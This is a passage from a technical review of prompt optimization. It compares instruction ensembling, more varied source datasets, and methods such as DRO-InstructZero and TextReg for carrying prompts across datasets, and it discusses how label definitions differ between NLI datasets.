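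### Several prompts, varied sources and narrower rules

Using all the instructions at test time and taking the most common answer is simpler than optimizing again. With plain APE's instructions, this approach raised accuracy from 78.4% to 81.3% on Flipkart and from 71.2% to 74.8% on OpenbookQA, but lowered it from 75.6% to 69.6% on SocialIQA, the source dataset. With the voting method's instructions, this approach reached 84.5% on Flipkart, close to the 85.1% of a single instruction made from correct labels.

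A more varied source dataset may also help. OpenbookQA had the widest vocabulary of the three common-sense datasets, with 58% of the distinct words in their pooled samples, and its instructions performed best on all three. Three datasets are too few to establish that variety helps, but MNLI, which covers ten genres, was also the better source in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Variety does not make up for a difference in definitions, since BERT did little better on SICK after training on SNLI and MNLI together.

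Another approach changes the search objective. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) searches for the prompt with the best worst-case score across data distributions near the one sampled, and reports gains of about 25 points on code debugging under a change of domain. TextReg, from Fu and colleagues, instead limits how the prompt is rewritten. It discards criticism that applies to a single example, favours rules that have come up repeatedly, and asks for a shorter or more general version when an edit makes the prompt longer or narrower. TextReg scored below the fixed step-by-step prompt in two of the 24 comparisons, while TextGrad did so in 14. Neither method has results on NLI.

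None of these remedies helps when the same label means different things in different datasets. For that, the instruction has to define the labels. Naming the permitted labels, as Pecher and colleagues' instruction prompts did, would not determine which label the pair about the boats should get. An instruction could state that both sentences describe the same event or, for CB, that the label depends on which way the speaker leans. Solved examples from the new dataset could convey the same conventions without stating them.

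However, the more exactly an instruction's definitions fit one dataset's labels, the less reason there is to expect the instruction to carry over. For example, an instruction with CB's rule about the speaker's leaning should do better on CB and worse on MNLI. The practical alternative is to keep the general part of the instruction and replace the definitions for each dataset.
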